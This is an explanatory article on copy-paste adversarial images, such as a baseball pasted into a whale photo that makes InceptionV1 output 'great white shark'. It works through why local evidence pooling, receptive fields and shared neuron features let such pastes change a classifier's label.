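# Copy-paste adversarial images: what pasted objects show about the features image classifiers use

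## What a copy-paste image is and what it is meant to test

A copy-paste adversarial image is a photograph with a piece of another photograph pasted into it that causes an image classifier to mislabel the result. The best-known case comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019). They pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. InceptionV1, a classifier that won a leading recognition contest in 2014, then labelled the photograph "great white shark". When they used a larger baseball, it labelled the photograph "baseball".

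Carter and colleagues had made pictures of what the parts of InceptionV1 respond to, and found one part that reacts both to the red stitching on a baseball and to the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark. They pasted in the baseball to check that interpretation. Carter (2019), in a Google post of the same title, describes the confusion as a sign of a shortcut in the model.

A copy-paste image involves three labels. The source class is the correct label of the original image (grey whale), the pasted class is the label of the added object (baseball), and the target class is the wrong label that the experimenter hopes to produce (great white shark). Researchers make these images to learn which features a classifier uses. A feature is a pattern in the input that some part of the network responds to. A network might recognise a shark by its teeth and fins, by the whole scene, or by something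 that no person would list as a property of sharks.

### What a convolutional classifier computes

A convolutional neural network turns a grid of pixels into a list of scores, one for each possible label. Each of its layers holds many small detectors, called units or neurons. A detector multiplies the numbers inside a small window by weights learned in training and adds up the results. The network applies the same detector at every position. In InceptionV1, which has about ten layers with hundreds of neurons each, every neuron runs hundreds of times on one image, once for each overlapping patch. A detector that responds to stitching will therefore respond to it about as well in a corner of the picture as in the middle.

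Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Carter and colleagues found textures and simple patterns in the early layers of InceptionV1. The middle layers had detectors for things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water. The features in the last layers were close to the output classes.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. Its size depends on each layer's window width k and stride s, the distance the window moves at each step. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that a stretch of r positions in a layer's output depends on s × r + (k − s) positions in its input. Applying this rule layer by layer, from a single unit back to the pixels, gives the size of the receptive field. Three layers with windows three wide and a stride of one give a receptive field seven pixels across, and a stride of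 two in the first layer widens it to eleven. With ten layers and several larger strides, the receptive field can cover a whole photograph.

The pixels in a receptive field do not all count equally, so the late units are probably less global than the size of their fields suggests. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, because central pixels affect the unit by many paths through the layers and pixels near the rim by very few. In a stack of n similar layers, the region with most of the influence grows with the square root of n, while the nominal field grows with n. Their proof covers simplified networks, and they also found that training widens the region, so the exact rates do not carry over to InceptionV1. Still, a unit centred on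 a pasted baseball probably depends much more on the baseball than on the far side of the picture.

Pooling replaces a group of neighbouring responses with one number, their maximum or their average. Many classifiers end with an average over the entire grid, which leaves one number per detector and discards where each response occurred. A last set of weights turns these numbers into logits, the raw scores of the classes. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all classes, so the probabilities add up to one. A class's probability can therefore rise just because another class's logit has dropped.

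The list of classes comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1 and most of the other networks in this literature. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes photographs from Flickr and other search engines, sorted into 1,000 object categories with one correct label per image. However, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of the images that researchers use for testing, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. The official label typically reflects the search query that found the picture, and often does not match the most prominent object.

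A classifier has to pick one label even when an image clearly shows two objects. For a photograph of a whale with a baseball in it, "whale" and "baseball" are both defensible labels, but "great white shark" is not.

### Naming a pasted object, and naming something absent

Experimenters paste objects into images in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a target-class paste, the object belongs to the class they want the classifier to output. For example, they paste a photograph of a toaster into a kitchen scene and see whether the label becomes "toaster". In a third-class paste, such as the baseball that produces the label "shark", the object belongs to neither the source class nor the target class.

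If pasting an object of the target class into an image changes the label, that is weak evidence about the features the network uses, because it may simply be labelling an object that is there. Any classifier that had to give a single label to an image containing a table and a toaster would sometimes choose "toaster", whatever features it used to recognise toasters.

Pasting a small picture of an object into a photograph usually doesn't make a classifier choose that object's class. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) pasted a picture of a real toaster into random ImageNet photographs as a control, and it was relatively poor at making the classifier report a toaster. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) pasted shrunken photographs of target-class objects into other scenes. The network gave the target class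 a mean probability of 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for an even spread over 1,000 classes. These results make it more surprising when a small object of some other class makes a network choose the target class.

The third-class paste can provide evidence of shared features. Suppose a network had separate and exact detectors for whales, baseballs and sharks. A pasted baseball would raise the baseball score, hide a little of the whale, and leave the shark score unchanged. "Shark" could win only if it already scored just below "whale" and the ball hid enough of the whale to reverse their order. An experimenter can check for that by covering the same area with something meaningless, and Carter and colleagues compared their pastes with patches of random noise. If the object produces the target class and the noise does not, the object's pixels are adding to the target's score, and something inside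 the network must connect the object to the target class. In another example, from Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee changed the network's answer from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

It remains open what connects the pasted object to the new label. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) sort their findings into two kinds. Pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope makes their network label it a carton, which they attribute to dataset bias; presumably the training photographs show a fair number of cats in boxes. Pasting in a black and white bird pushes the label toward "killer whale", and they suspect that the network's internal representation treats such birds and killer whales as equivalent. The cat case is evidence of objects that appear together,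 and only the killer whale case suggests a shared visual feature.

The pasted patch must also not contain the target object. Labels are not enough to ensure this, because a third of ImageNet's test photographs show several classes, and a picture labelled "cat" may well contain a carton. In their 2022 search, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell excluded every candidate patch for which the network ranked the target among its ten most likely classes. This filter also removes patches that look like the target to the network but do not contain it, and it would miss a carton that the network failed to recognise.

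### Perturbations, optimised patches and pasted photographs

Copy-paste images came out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. In the classic form, the alteration is too slight to see. The attacker starts from an image and uses gradient descent to search for a near copy that makes the target class as probable as possible, without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. At each step, the attacker computes how each pixel affects the target's probability and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it. These perturbations are very effective, but when magnified they tend to look like noise or faint texture, so a person can learn little from them about which features the network uses to recognize, say, a shark.

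In 2017, Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that adversarial changes be invisible. Their adversarial patch replaces part of the image, and its pixels are set by gradient descent. At each step, they pasted the patch into different photographs at random places, sizes and angles, then adjusted it to raise the average log-probability of the target class. The finished patch works on scenes that were not used to make it. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a tabletop with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

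They argue that because ImageNet counts one label per image as true, a network must learn to find the most "salient" item in the frame, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. This is plausible for the patch, but it looks too simple as a general account of what networks learn. Volkov and colleagues found that the official label often belongs to something other than the dominant object, though they re-annotated only the test photographs, so the training labels may be better or worse.

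An optimised patch is a far more reliable attack than a pasted photograph, as Carter and colleagues acknowledge, but it is weaker evidence about recognition. Gradient descent can set the pixels to anything, so even if the patch resembles a familiar object, the resemblance may have nothing to do with the effect. The two methods can work together, as in the example of the bee and the traffic light. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues first optimised patches through an image generator, adjusting the generator's internal code instead of the pixels. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. The circles suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect, and a test with an ordinary, unoptimised photograph of one confirmed it.

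The experimenter can still choose which photograph to paste. Trying a thousand objects and reporting the one that worked is also a kind of optimisation, though a much weaker one.

### Four accounts of the changed label

Researchers have several explanations to choose from when a third-class paste works.

One account is that networks build classes out of attribute-like features, meaning describable parts or properties that several classes share. *Zoom In*, an essay on studying networks neuron by neuron, describes how a network puts together a dog head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Carter and colleagues found that InceptionV1's evidence for "fireboat" consists of windows, a crane and water, and that the windows alone count more toward "streetcar" than toward "fireboat". On this account, a pasted object supplies a part that the network uses to recognize the target class.

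Another possibility is that the network adds up local evidence without regard to arrangement. Each patch of the image contributes to the class scores in the same way whether the teeth are in front of the fin or above it. The evidence could still come from attribute-like features, since this possibility concerns only how the network combines it.

If a classifier relies on global context, its label depends on the whole scene, including the background, the layout and the relations between objects. The whale photograph doesn't test this well because the sea suits a shark as well as a whale. Carter and colleagues saw the same water detectors contribute to "seashore", "starfish" and "sea lion". But water is also a local texture, so a network can rely heavily on backgrounds without representing the scene as a whole.

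The last explanation is accidental overlap, in which one detector serves two unrelated concepts. Few training photographs contain both, so training does little to separate them. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several concepts with no evident relation. Carter and colleagues use a milder term, "multi-use" features, for detectors that react to very different things that look alike. The baseball falls somewhere between an attribute and an accidental overlap, because a jagged red line on a pale surface is easy to describe, but people wouldn't normally call it a part of a shark.

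In their pure forms the four accounts lead to different expectations.

| Account | A small third-class object goes in | The object moves | The object grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-like features combined into classes | The target wins if the object has a describable part in common with it; other objects with that part work too | The effect weakens where the part no longer fits the rest of the target, if the combination depends on layout | The effect peaks when the part has its usual size in the target class |
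| Local evidence summed without arrangement | The target gains from any patch with the right local patterns, however odd it looks in the scene | Almost no change, unless the object now hides something important | The effect grows with the area that the patterns cover |
| Global context | The source label holds, or gives way to a class that usually appears with such an object in such a scene | The effect depends on whether the new position makes sense in the scene | Little happens until the object takes over much of the scene |
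| Accidental overlap | The target wins with a few particular objects that have no evident relation to it; another network may not make the same mistake | Almost no change, since the same detector runs everywhere | The effect comes and goes with the sizes to which the detector responds |

Enlarging the pasted object is the least informative of the three manipulations. Every account predicts that a big enough baseball should be labeled "baseball", so only intermediate sizes can distinguish the accounts. Moving the object is a better test of context and layout, but it cannot distinguish summed local evidence from accidental overlap. An experimenter has to vary the object itself to do that, for instance by pasting in a plain white ball or a red zip on pale cloth. If the zip also produces the label "great white shark", the network is responding to a pattern that people can name, whether or not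 they would have thought of it as a property of sharks.

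## How a small patch can change the label of a whole image

Pasting a small baseball into an image can change its label from "grey whale" to "great white shark" even if the network only adds up local evidence at the end. If a classifier ends with global average pooling and a single linear layer, each logit is an average over the whole grid plus a constant, so we can calculate how much a patch of a given size can change it.

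### From local scores to a logit

Suppose the last convolutional layer has n positions, and let h₁ be the list of detector responses at the first position, h₂ the list at the second, and so on. Pooling averages these lists. For each class, the linear layer multiplies every detector's average by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. If w is the list of weights for one class and b is its bias, the logit z of that class is

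z = w · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n + b

Weighting an average gives the same result as averaging the weighted values, so

z = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ)/n + b

Each term w·h is a local class score, the support that one position gives to the class. The logit is the average of these scores plus the bias. Karjauv (2026) derives this in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* and uses it to compute local scores in trained networks by applying the last layer at every position before pooling. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) had already used such weighted sums to map the regions that support a class. The derivation also applies to InceptionV1, whose logits, as Carter and colleagues note, depend linearly on the activations of its last layer before the classifier.

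Training supplies only one label per image, so the local scores may not reflect what is at each position. Karjauv tested this with artificial pictures of three to five geometric symbols, only one of which, chosen at random, supplied the label. A network trained from scratch on these pictures matched the label about 26% of the time, as expected if it always chose one of the visible symbols. Yet at 94% of the positions that overlapped a symbol, the highest local score was for a symbol that was there, so the network had learned to recognize objects locally without local labels.

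The local predictions are much less reliable in photographs. Karjauv found that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled 80% of ImageNet test images correctly but predicted the right class at only 34% of the positions overlapping the object. The average can still be correct if the wrong positions predict different classes from one another, which is presumably what happens here.

Now paste in a patch that covers a fraction f of the positions, and assume for the moment that it changes only those positions. Each logit becomes

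(1 − f) × (average score of the scene) + f × (average score of the patch) + bias

The patch replaces a fraction f of the evidence for every class at once, including classes that appear in neither photograph.

### A worked example with a whale, a shark and a baseball

The numbers in this example are invented, and the biases are zero. Each position in the scene scores 10 for whale, 8 for shark and 0 for baseball. Each position in the patch scores 0 for whale, 30 for shark and 60 for baseball.

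A single detector could produce these patch scores. Suppose it responds to red stitching with strength 10, and the last layer gives it a weight of 6 for baseball, 3 for shark and 0 for whale. Raising its average response by one unit then raises the baseball logit by 6 and the shark logit by 3. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a method for locating the evidence for a label, derives the general rule that the slope of a class score with respect to a detector's average response is the detector's weight for that class.

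The whale logit is 10 − 10f, the shark logit is 8 + 22f and the baseball logit is 60f.

| Fraction covered by the patch | Whale | Shark | Baseball | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | grey whale |
| 0.10 | 9 | 10.2 | 6 | great white shark |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 15 | baseball |

The shark score exceeds the whale score when 8 + 22f > 10 − 10f, or f > 1/16. The baseball score exceeds the shark score when 60f > 8 + 22f, or f > 0.21 approximately. On a seven-by-seven grid, the label is therefore "great white shark" when the ball covers four to ten of the 49 positions. Carter and colleagues saw the labels change in the same order when they enlarged the baseball in a real image.

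Shark wins over a range of patch sizes because it ranks second in both the scene and the patch. The scene supports whale most and shark almost as much, and the patch supports baseball most and shark to a lesser degree. When the two are mixed, a class that ranks second in both can score higher than either winner. At f = 1/7, for example, whale and baseball tie with logits of about 8.6, while shark has a logit of 11.1.

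No step in this calculation relates the ball to the whale, so the network can produce this result without representing a round object beside an animal or treating the stitching as that animal's teeth. Finding that a middle range of sizes produces a third class is therefore poor evidence that a network combines the two objects into a new interpretation.

The calculation requires the patch to support shark. If the patch scored 0 for shark, the shark logit would be 8(1 − f), always below the whale's 10(1 − f), and the label would change directly from whale to baseball. Here the patch must score more than 12 for shark, a fifth of its baseball score, for the label to be "shark" at some ball size.

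### Why similar classes flip easily

The starting gap between the source and the target matters as much as the patch. If g is the source's lead over the target in the scene, and d is the target's lead over the source in the patch, the target overtakes the source when f is greater than g/(g + d). For whale and shark, this threshold is 2/(2 + 30), or 1/16.

A class less similar to whale than shark is, such as teapot, might score −10 in the scene but the same 30 in the patch. Teapot then starts 20 points behind whale and doesn't overtake it until the patch covers 40% of the positions. Baseball has the highest score well before that, so no size of ball gives the label "teapot". With these patch scores, a target class needs a scene score above 5 to have the highest score at some patch size.

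Similar classes tend to have close logits before a patch is added because many of the same detectors support both. Water, grey skin and a smooth body presumably count toward both whale and shark, so a whale photograph raises both logits. The patch then only has to supply evidence of the few features that distinguish the two classes.

Results from ordinary adversarial perturbations fit this account. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examined images that were altered to fool one network, without targeting a particular wrong label, and then tested on another. In about 60% of the resulting errors, the wrong label was one of the top three classes for the unaltered image, and in about 70% it was one of the top five.

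The relevant similarity is the one the network measures, which can differ from similarity in meaning. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020), attacks on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) usually led to labels close to the original in both appearance and meaning. In a few cases, the new label was far from the original in meaning but had similar visual patterns.

Pasted photographs have the same limit. Casper and colleagues tried to make their network label clothing as things found in traffic. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images of its source class, though 54% worked on at least one image. A gap that varies between images would explain the difference, since one particular shirt may be close to the target class even if shirts in general are far from it. The experiment didn't measure the gaps, however, so this is a guess.

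Optimised patches get around the limit by making d very large. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels and made 99.9% of its ImageNet labels wrong. The patches tended to create extremely large local scores for the wrong class, and a few extreme values can shift an average a lot. The local scores of a natural photograph of a baseball are not optimised, so the experimenter depends much more on a small starting gap.

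### Where real networks depart from the calculation

The example assumes that the evidence for whale is spread evenly across the image, but in a photograph some positions matter far more than others. Suppose that a tenth of the positions, covering the whale's head, score 55 for whale and the rest score 5. The average is still 10. If a blank patch that scores 0 for everything covers exactly the head, the averages become 4.5 for whale and 7.2 for shark, so the label changes to "great white shark" even without a baseball. The same patch over open water leaves whale ahead, 9.5 to 7.2. A control patch therefore has to cover the same positions as the baseball.

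A patch also changes positions it doesn't cover, because each position's receptive field extends far beyond its own cell in the grid. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives widths of 212 pixels for VGG16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 699 for the second version of Inception, while input photographs are typically 224 pixels wide. Neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so their fields overlap almost completely.

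According to Xiang and colleagues, the number of positions that a patch can affect along one side of the grid is (p + r − 1)/s, rounded up, where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the spacing between positions. A patch with 3% of the pixels of a 224-pixel image is about 39 pixels wide. For ResNet-50, the formula gives 17 positions along a side, but the grid has only seven, so in principle such a patch can influence every local score in the image.

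Most pixels in a unit's receptive field influence it only weakly, and those near the centre influence it most. Luo and colleagues measured this in a network trained to label street scenes. Its top units had nominal receptive fields 505 pixels wide, but only a region about 150 pixels across had a noticeable effect. A region that size would still cover much of a 224-pixel-wide photograph.

Attacks by Xiang and colleagues show roughly how far a patch's effect spreads. ResNet-50's local predictions were wrong at 59.9% of positions in clean images and at 84.4% once the patch was present. That increase of 24.5 percentage points is about twelve cells on a seven-by-seven grid, while the patch's 3% of the image area is about one and a half cells. These patches were optimised to cause errors, so a pasted baseball probably affects fewer positions. Still, the f in the calculation can't simply be the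 ball's share of the pixels. Some networks have receptive fields small enough to keep f close to that share, but InceptionV1 does not.

A position at the edge of a patch responds to both the ball and the whale, and its score need not lie between the scene's score and the patch's score. Karjauv tested a photograph of a garden spider on its web. ResNet-50 labelled the positions around the spider "spider web", but when a solid block covered the spider, some of them switched to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider. ResNet-50 still labelled the web positions "spider web", and they switched again when the block was put back. The colour of the block made no difference. This is one photograph, and Karjauv leaves the cause open, but a block with no spider in it added evidence for a spider nearby. The artificial edges of a pasted photograph could also have effects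 of their own.

The layers before pooling aren't linear. A typical unit adds a bias to the sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit has a bias of −5 and receives 3 from pale skin and 3 from red stitching, either feature alone gives −2, so the output is zero, but both together give an output of 1. A network with many such units could respond to a combination of whale and ball that neither photograph contains. Researchers test for interaction to detect this kind of effect. The final average would still be exact, but the scores that go into it would already depend on both objects.

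Some networks also have nonlinear layers after the last convolution. VGG16, for instance, ends in several fully connected layers, so its logits aren't averages of local scores. Karjauv compared two versions of ResNet-18, one with the usual linear layer after pooling and one with three layers. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 70.5% and 71.4%, but the share of object positions with the correct local answer was 52.8% in the first and only 16.3% in the second. One explanation Karjauv offers is that the extra layers use combinations of features that come together only after pooling. In such a network, having both a ball and a whale in the image could affect the label wherever they appear.

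### What a linear approximation of later layers leaves out

To study features in the middle of InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues estimated how activity there affects the logits several layers later, treating everything in between as linear. For each position, they multiplied each detector's response by its gradient, the rate at which a class's logit rises as that response increases, and added up the products. At the last layer, each gradient is the detector's weight divided by the number of positions, so the sum is the position's exact contribution to the logit, which is its local score divided by the number of positions. In earlier layers, the sum is an estimate that holds for small changes around one particular image.

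Pasting in a baseball is a large change, so a linear estimate based on small changes can be wrong. In the original whale photograph, the unit that needs both skin and stitching receives 3 from the skin, and its bias of −5 brings the total to −2, so it is off. A slight increase in stitching leaves it off, so its slope is zero and the linear estimate is that stitching will have no effect through this unit. The actual paste adds 3, which raises the total to 1 and switches the unit on. A paste can also cause the opposite error by switching off a unit that the linear estimate assumed would keep contributing.

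The gradient also depends on the rest of the image. Carter and colleagues built an activation atlas, a map of features, from a million photographs. Its labels show estimates averaged over many positions from different photographs. They report that in early layers these averages are very small and the top classes are fairly arbitrary, because a texture is weak evidence of the class without its surroundings. A texture can therefore have almost no average effect on "great white shark" and still raise that logit considerably in a photograph that already contains grey skin and open water.

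## Examples designed by people who read the network's features

Carter and colleagues chose the baseball because of something they saw in a map of InceptionV1's features. Two later groups described individual neurons, one with logical formulas and the other with captions, and used the descriptions to decide what to paste. In all three projects, the researchers pasted objects to test a prediction. How much a success proves depends on what they had described before the trial and how many other objects they tried.

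### How an activation atlas suggests an object

To make an activation atlas of one layer, Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1. For each photograph, they recorded the layer's activity at one random position as a list of numbers, one for each detector (512 in some layers). They then used UMAP to turn each list into a point on a plane, with similar lists near each other. Finally, they drew a grid over the plane and averaged the lists in each cell.

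A list of averages is hard for a person to interpret, so they made a picture, or icon, for each list. A program starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts it repeatedly until the network's response resembles the averaged list, v. The usual goal is to maximize the dot product h · v, where h is the network's response to the current image. Carter and colleagues found it helpful to multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v, which favors images that activate the detectors in the same proportions as in v.

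For example, suppose v is (1, 1), so two detectors should respond equally. An image that produces the response (10, 0) has a dot product of 10 with v, while one that produces (4, 4) has a dot product of 8, even though its proportions are right. The squared cosine is 0.5 for the first image and 1 for the second. Multiplying each dot product by the squared cosine gives 5 and 8, so the second image now scores higher.

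Each icon also has a label, the class that its activity supports most according to the averaged linear estimate.

An atlas for a single class leaves out activity that contributes little to that class. A strict filter keeps only activity that supports the class more than any other class. For "snorkel", this gives icons of ocean and colourful masks, but it can leave out fish, which often appear with snorkellers but may support another class more strongly. When Carter and colleagues compared two classes, they used a looser filter, which keeps any activity that contributes a lot to the class, whatever else it supports. They needed it to find the baseball icon in the shark atlas, because the activity behind that icon supports "baseball" most and the stricter filter would have removed it.

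In a comparison of two classes, an icon's horizontal position is its support for one class minus its support for the other. This is an estimate of d, the lead that a patch gives the target class over the source class, so icons near the edge of the plot are the best candidates for pasting.

### A locomotive, a baseball and some noodles

Carter and colleagues compared the icons for "snorkel" with those for "scuba diver". The snorkel icons included clear tubes and bird-like creatures. The scuba icons included shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, and the feature shown in this last icon also strongly supported the label "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network uses its locomotive detectors to identify a diver's air tanks. When they added a picture of a steam locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller, the label changed to "scuba diver".

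Comparing whales and sharks led to the baseball in the same way. In his Google post, Carter writes that the shark atlas contained water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something that looked like a baseball. The activity behind this icon supported many kinds of balls, "baseball" most strongly.

Some photographs of whales and sharks are hard to tell apart anyway. In MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, a reporter describes a photograph of a fin in rough water that Chris Olah, one of the atlas's creators, brought up. The reporter wouldn't guess whether the fin belonged to a whale or a shark. The network's whale and shark scores may also start close together for a photograph like that.

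OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes the third comparison, between "frying pan" and "wok". Many of the differences were in shape, with frying pans more squarish and woks rounder and deeper. The wok side also had noodles, whose activity strongly supported "carbonara". Adding noodles to the corner of a frying pan photograph could change its label to "wok". Carter and colleagues report that the noodles lowered the "frying pan" score less than the other pastes lowered the scores for their original labels. This fits the position of the noodle icons, which were nearer the middle of the plot.

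The noodle error has a different cause from the other two. Locomotives are unrelated to divers, and OpenAI attributes errors of that sort to overloaded feature detectors. Noodles are associated with woks, however, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set has more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. The network has probably learned a real pattern in its training photographs, but the presence of noodles doesn't make a pan a wok.

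In all three cases, the icon's label named a class to paste, so the researchers didn't have to rely only on their own reading of a strange picture. They predicted that a real photograph of the object would produce activity like the icon's, and that this activity would raise the target class's score relative to the source class's. For an icon from the last layer before the classifier, the second prediction follows directly from the network's weights, so the paste mainly tests the first, and whether a small patch produces enough of this activity to change the label.

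A successful paste leaves another part of the explanation untested. The label "great white shark" indicates that a baseball supplies evidence for sharks, but not that the same detector responds to the teeth and mouths of real sharks, or that the locomotive detector responds to air tanks. Carter and colleagues inferred those responses from the icons and the classes they support. An experimenter could test the inference by covering the mouths in shark photographs and measuring whether the detector's activity and the shark score fall, or by pasting a shark's mouth into a sports scene and measuring whether the baseball score rises.

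### The test on 1,000 photographs of each source class

In a larger test, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches for each case, including the original one, on 1,000 training photographs of the source class. The label changed to the target class in about two in five photographs. When they also chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size, it changed in about half.

Choosing both corner and size raised the success rate by only about ten percentage points. If the four corners were independent attempts with a 40% chance of success each, at least one would succeed in 87% of photographs. Success must therefore depend much more on the patch and the photograph than on the corner. We would expect this from a network that adds up local evidence with little regard to position. But the corners are usually away from the main object, so the test doesn't show what happens when a baseball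 lies where a shark's mouth would be.

Success rates also varied a lot between patches. According to OpenAI, noodles fooled the network 45% of the time, and some patches aimed at overloaded detectors succeeded up to 93% of the time. The overall rate was 40% to 50%, so other patches must have worked much less often. The weak patches could be as informative as the strong ones. For instance, if baseballs with hidden stitching rarely produced "great white shark", that would support the claim that the stitching matters.

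Carter and colleagues compared the pasted objects with patches of random noise. These patches are a fair control for the effect of covering part of the original image if the experimenter can choose their corner and size in the same way as for the objects. They are a weaker control for the effect of adding an object, because noise has no outline, shading or smooth surfaces, and a network may respond to these in any photographed object. Pasting in an object that the atlas doesn't connect with the target class, such as a teapot, would test whether the choice of object matters.

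Carter and colleagues tested only one network. They report that not every pair of classes revealed a working patch, and that some icons led to patches with little or no effect. The figure of two in five comes from three pairs of classes in which a paste had already worked, so it isn't an estimate of how often predictions from an atlas are correct.

The atlas depends on several choices. UMAP and t-SNE, another method of arranging the lists, can produce different maps from the same activity, and averaging over cells of the wrong size can hide a feature. Maps of two networks are hard to compare even when the networks differ only slightly, so an atlas of a second network would not easily show whether it has the same baseball feature. Pasting the same baseball into the same photographs would, however, show whether the second network makes the same error.

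### Fitting a formula to a neuron

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for descriptions of neurons automatically instead of reading icons. They studied ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on photographs labelled with scenes such as "corridor" and "swimming hole" (the Places365 dataset). For each of the 512 neurons in the network's last convolutional layer, they looked for a logical formula that is true of the image regions where the neuron responds. One neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

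Their method needs photographs in which people have marked what each pixel belongs to. Mu and Andreas used a set with 1,105 concepts, which are scenes, objects, parts and colours. They enlarged each neuron's grid of responses to the size of the photograph and counted the neuron as active wherever its response was in its top 0.5% over the whole set. They then scored each formula by its overlap with the active pixels:

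overlap score = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where the neuron is active, the formula is true, or both)

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if there is no overlap.

Suppose a neuron is active at 100 pixels, and 60 of them are among the 200 pixels that show water. The union of these two sets contains 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 pixels, so the formula "water" scores 60/240, or 0.25. Suppose also that half of the water is blue, and only five of the active pixels are in the blue half. The formula "water AND NOT blue" is true of 100 pixels, 55 of which are active. It scores 55/145, or about 0.38, so the longer formula describes this neuron better.

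There are too many formulas to test, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, combines each with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best results for the next round. They stopped at formulas of ten concepts because longer ones improved the scores very little. The search is fast, but it can miss a good formula if the shorter formulas that lead to it score poorly.

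The mean overlap score was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with ten. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", which scored 0.05. The ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Someone who relied on the one-word label would have pasted in a bullring and might not have thought to try a tennis court.

These scores look very low for explanations, partly because of how they are calculated. The neuron is active at only 0.5% of pixels, so a concept that covers 5% of pixels can't score higher than 0.1, even if the neuron never responds to anything else. But a neuron that responds to many things outside the formula could also score 0.1, so we can't judge how complete the description is from the score alone.

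### Blue water, an igloo and a cradle

Mu and Andreas studied neurons that feed directly into the class scores and listed those with the largest weights for several scenes. Many of these made sense, such as neurons for water and foliage that count toward "swimming hole". They then chose neurons that were polysemantic or seemed to reflect a spurious correlation, and used the formulas describing those neurons to alter photographs by hand. They called the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples to distinguish them from imperceptible perturbations.

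One of the neurons that contribute to ResNet-18's "clean room" output also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's classification changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

A neuron for water that isn't blue is a major contributor to "swimming hole". Making the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole changed the answer to "grotto". This example changes a colour instead of pasting an object, and the formula predicts only part of the result. Blue water should reduce the neuron's response and lower the "swimming hole" score, but the formula doesn't predict which scene will win instead. "Grotto" may already have had the second-highest score, or blue water may add evidence for it through other neurons.

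Mu and Andreas also tested the altered photographs on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, three other networks trained on Places365. Blue water led many of the models to predict "grotto", which Mu and Andreas see as a sign of bias in the training data. The igloo's effect wasn't consistent across models, so they consider it an artefact of ResNet-18.

An error that several networks make is more likely to matter in practice, but a neuron in ResNet-18 explains it less completely, because the other networks don't have that neuron. The common cause is probably in the photographs and labels the networks were trained on. Perhaps grottoes in Places365 tend to have bluer water than swimming holes, in which case the color is a reasonable clue. The igloo error is rarer and better explained by a quirk of one neuron, which fits the account of accidental overlap.

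In an appendix, Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the object in three examples. When the object was too small, the classifier usually kept the original label. Once it was large enough, the igloo quite reliably produced "clean room". A cradle pasted into a street produced "fire escape" less reliably. Laundry machines pasted into a forest path, meant to produce "viaduct", sometimes produced a different class such as "aqueduct".

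The answer "aqueduct" counts as a failure if the experimenter predicted "viaduct", but it supports the explanation if the neuron detects something both structures share. One neuron in the same layer has a formula that begins with "aqueduct OR viaduct" and also includes arches. If the laundry machines' round doors excite a neuron like this one, either answer would make sense. Counting only exact hits on the target class can therefore underestimate how well an explanation predicts a network's behaviour.

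The cradle example shows that a neuron with a strange formula doesn't necessarily respond to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas describe a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They judged that it detects vertical rails, a concept that the photographs' annotations don't include. If this neuron caused the error, the network confused a cradle with a fire escape because both have rails, a part that people can describe. An experimenter could check this by pasting a garden fence into the image.

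Mu and Andreas point out that a formula can only contain concepts that people have marked, and they warn against treating these explanations as proof of what causes a decision. A pasted igloo changes the activity of many neurons, not only the one whose formula suggested it. A successful paste is therefore consistent with the formula but doesn't prove that this neuron changed the label. An experimenter could test that by holding the neuron at its original level with the igloo present. If the label returns to "corridor", the neuron was necessary for the error.

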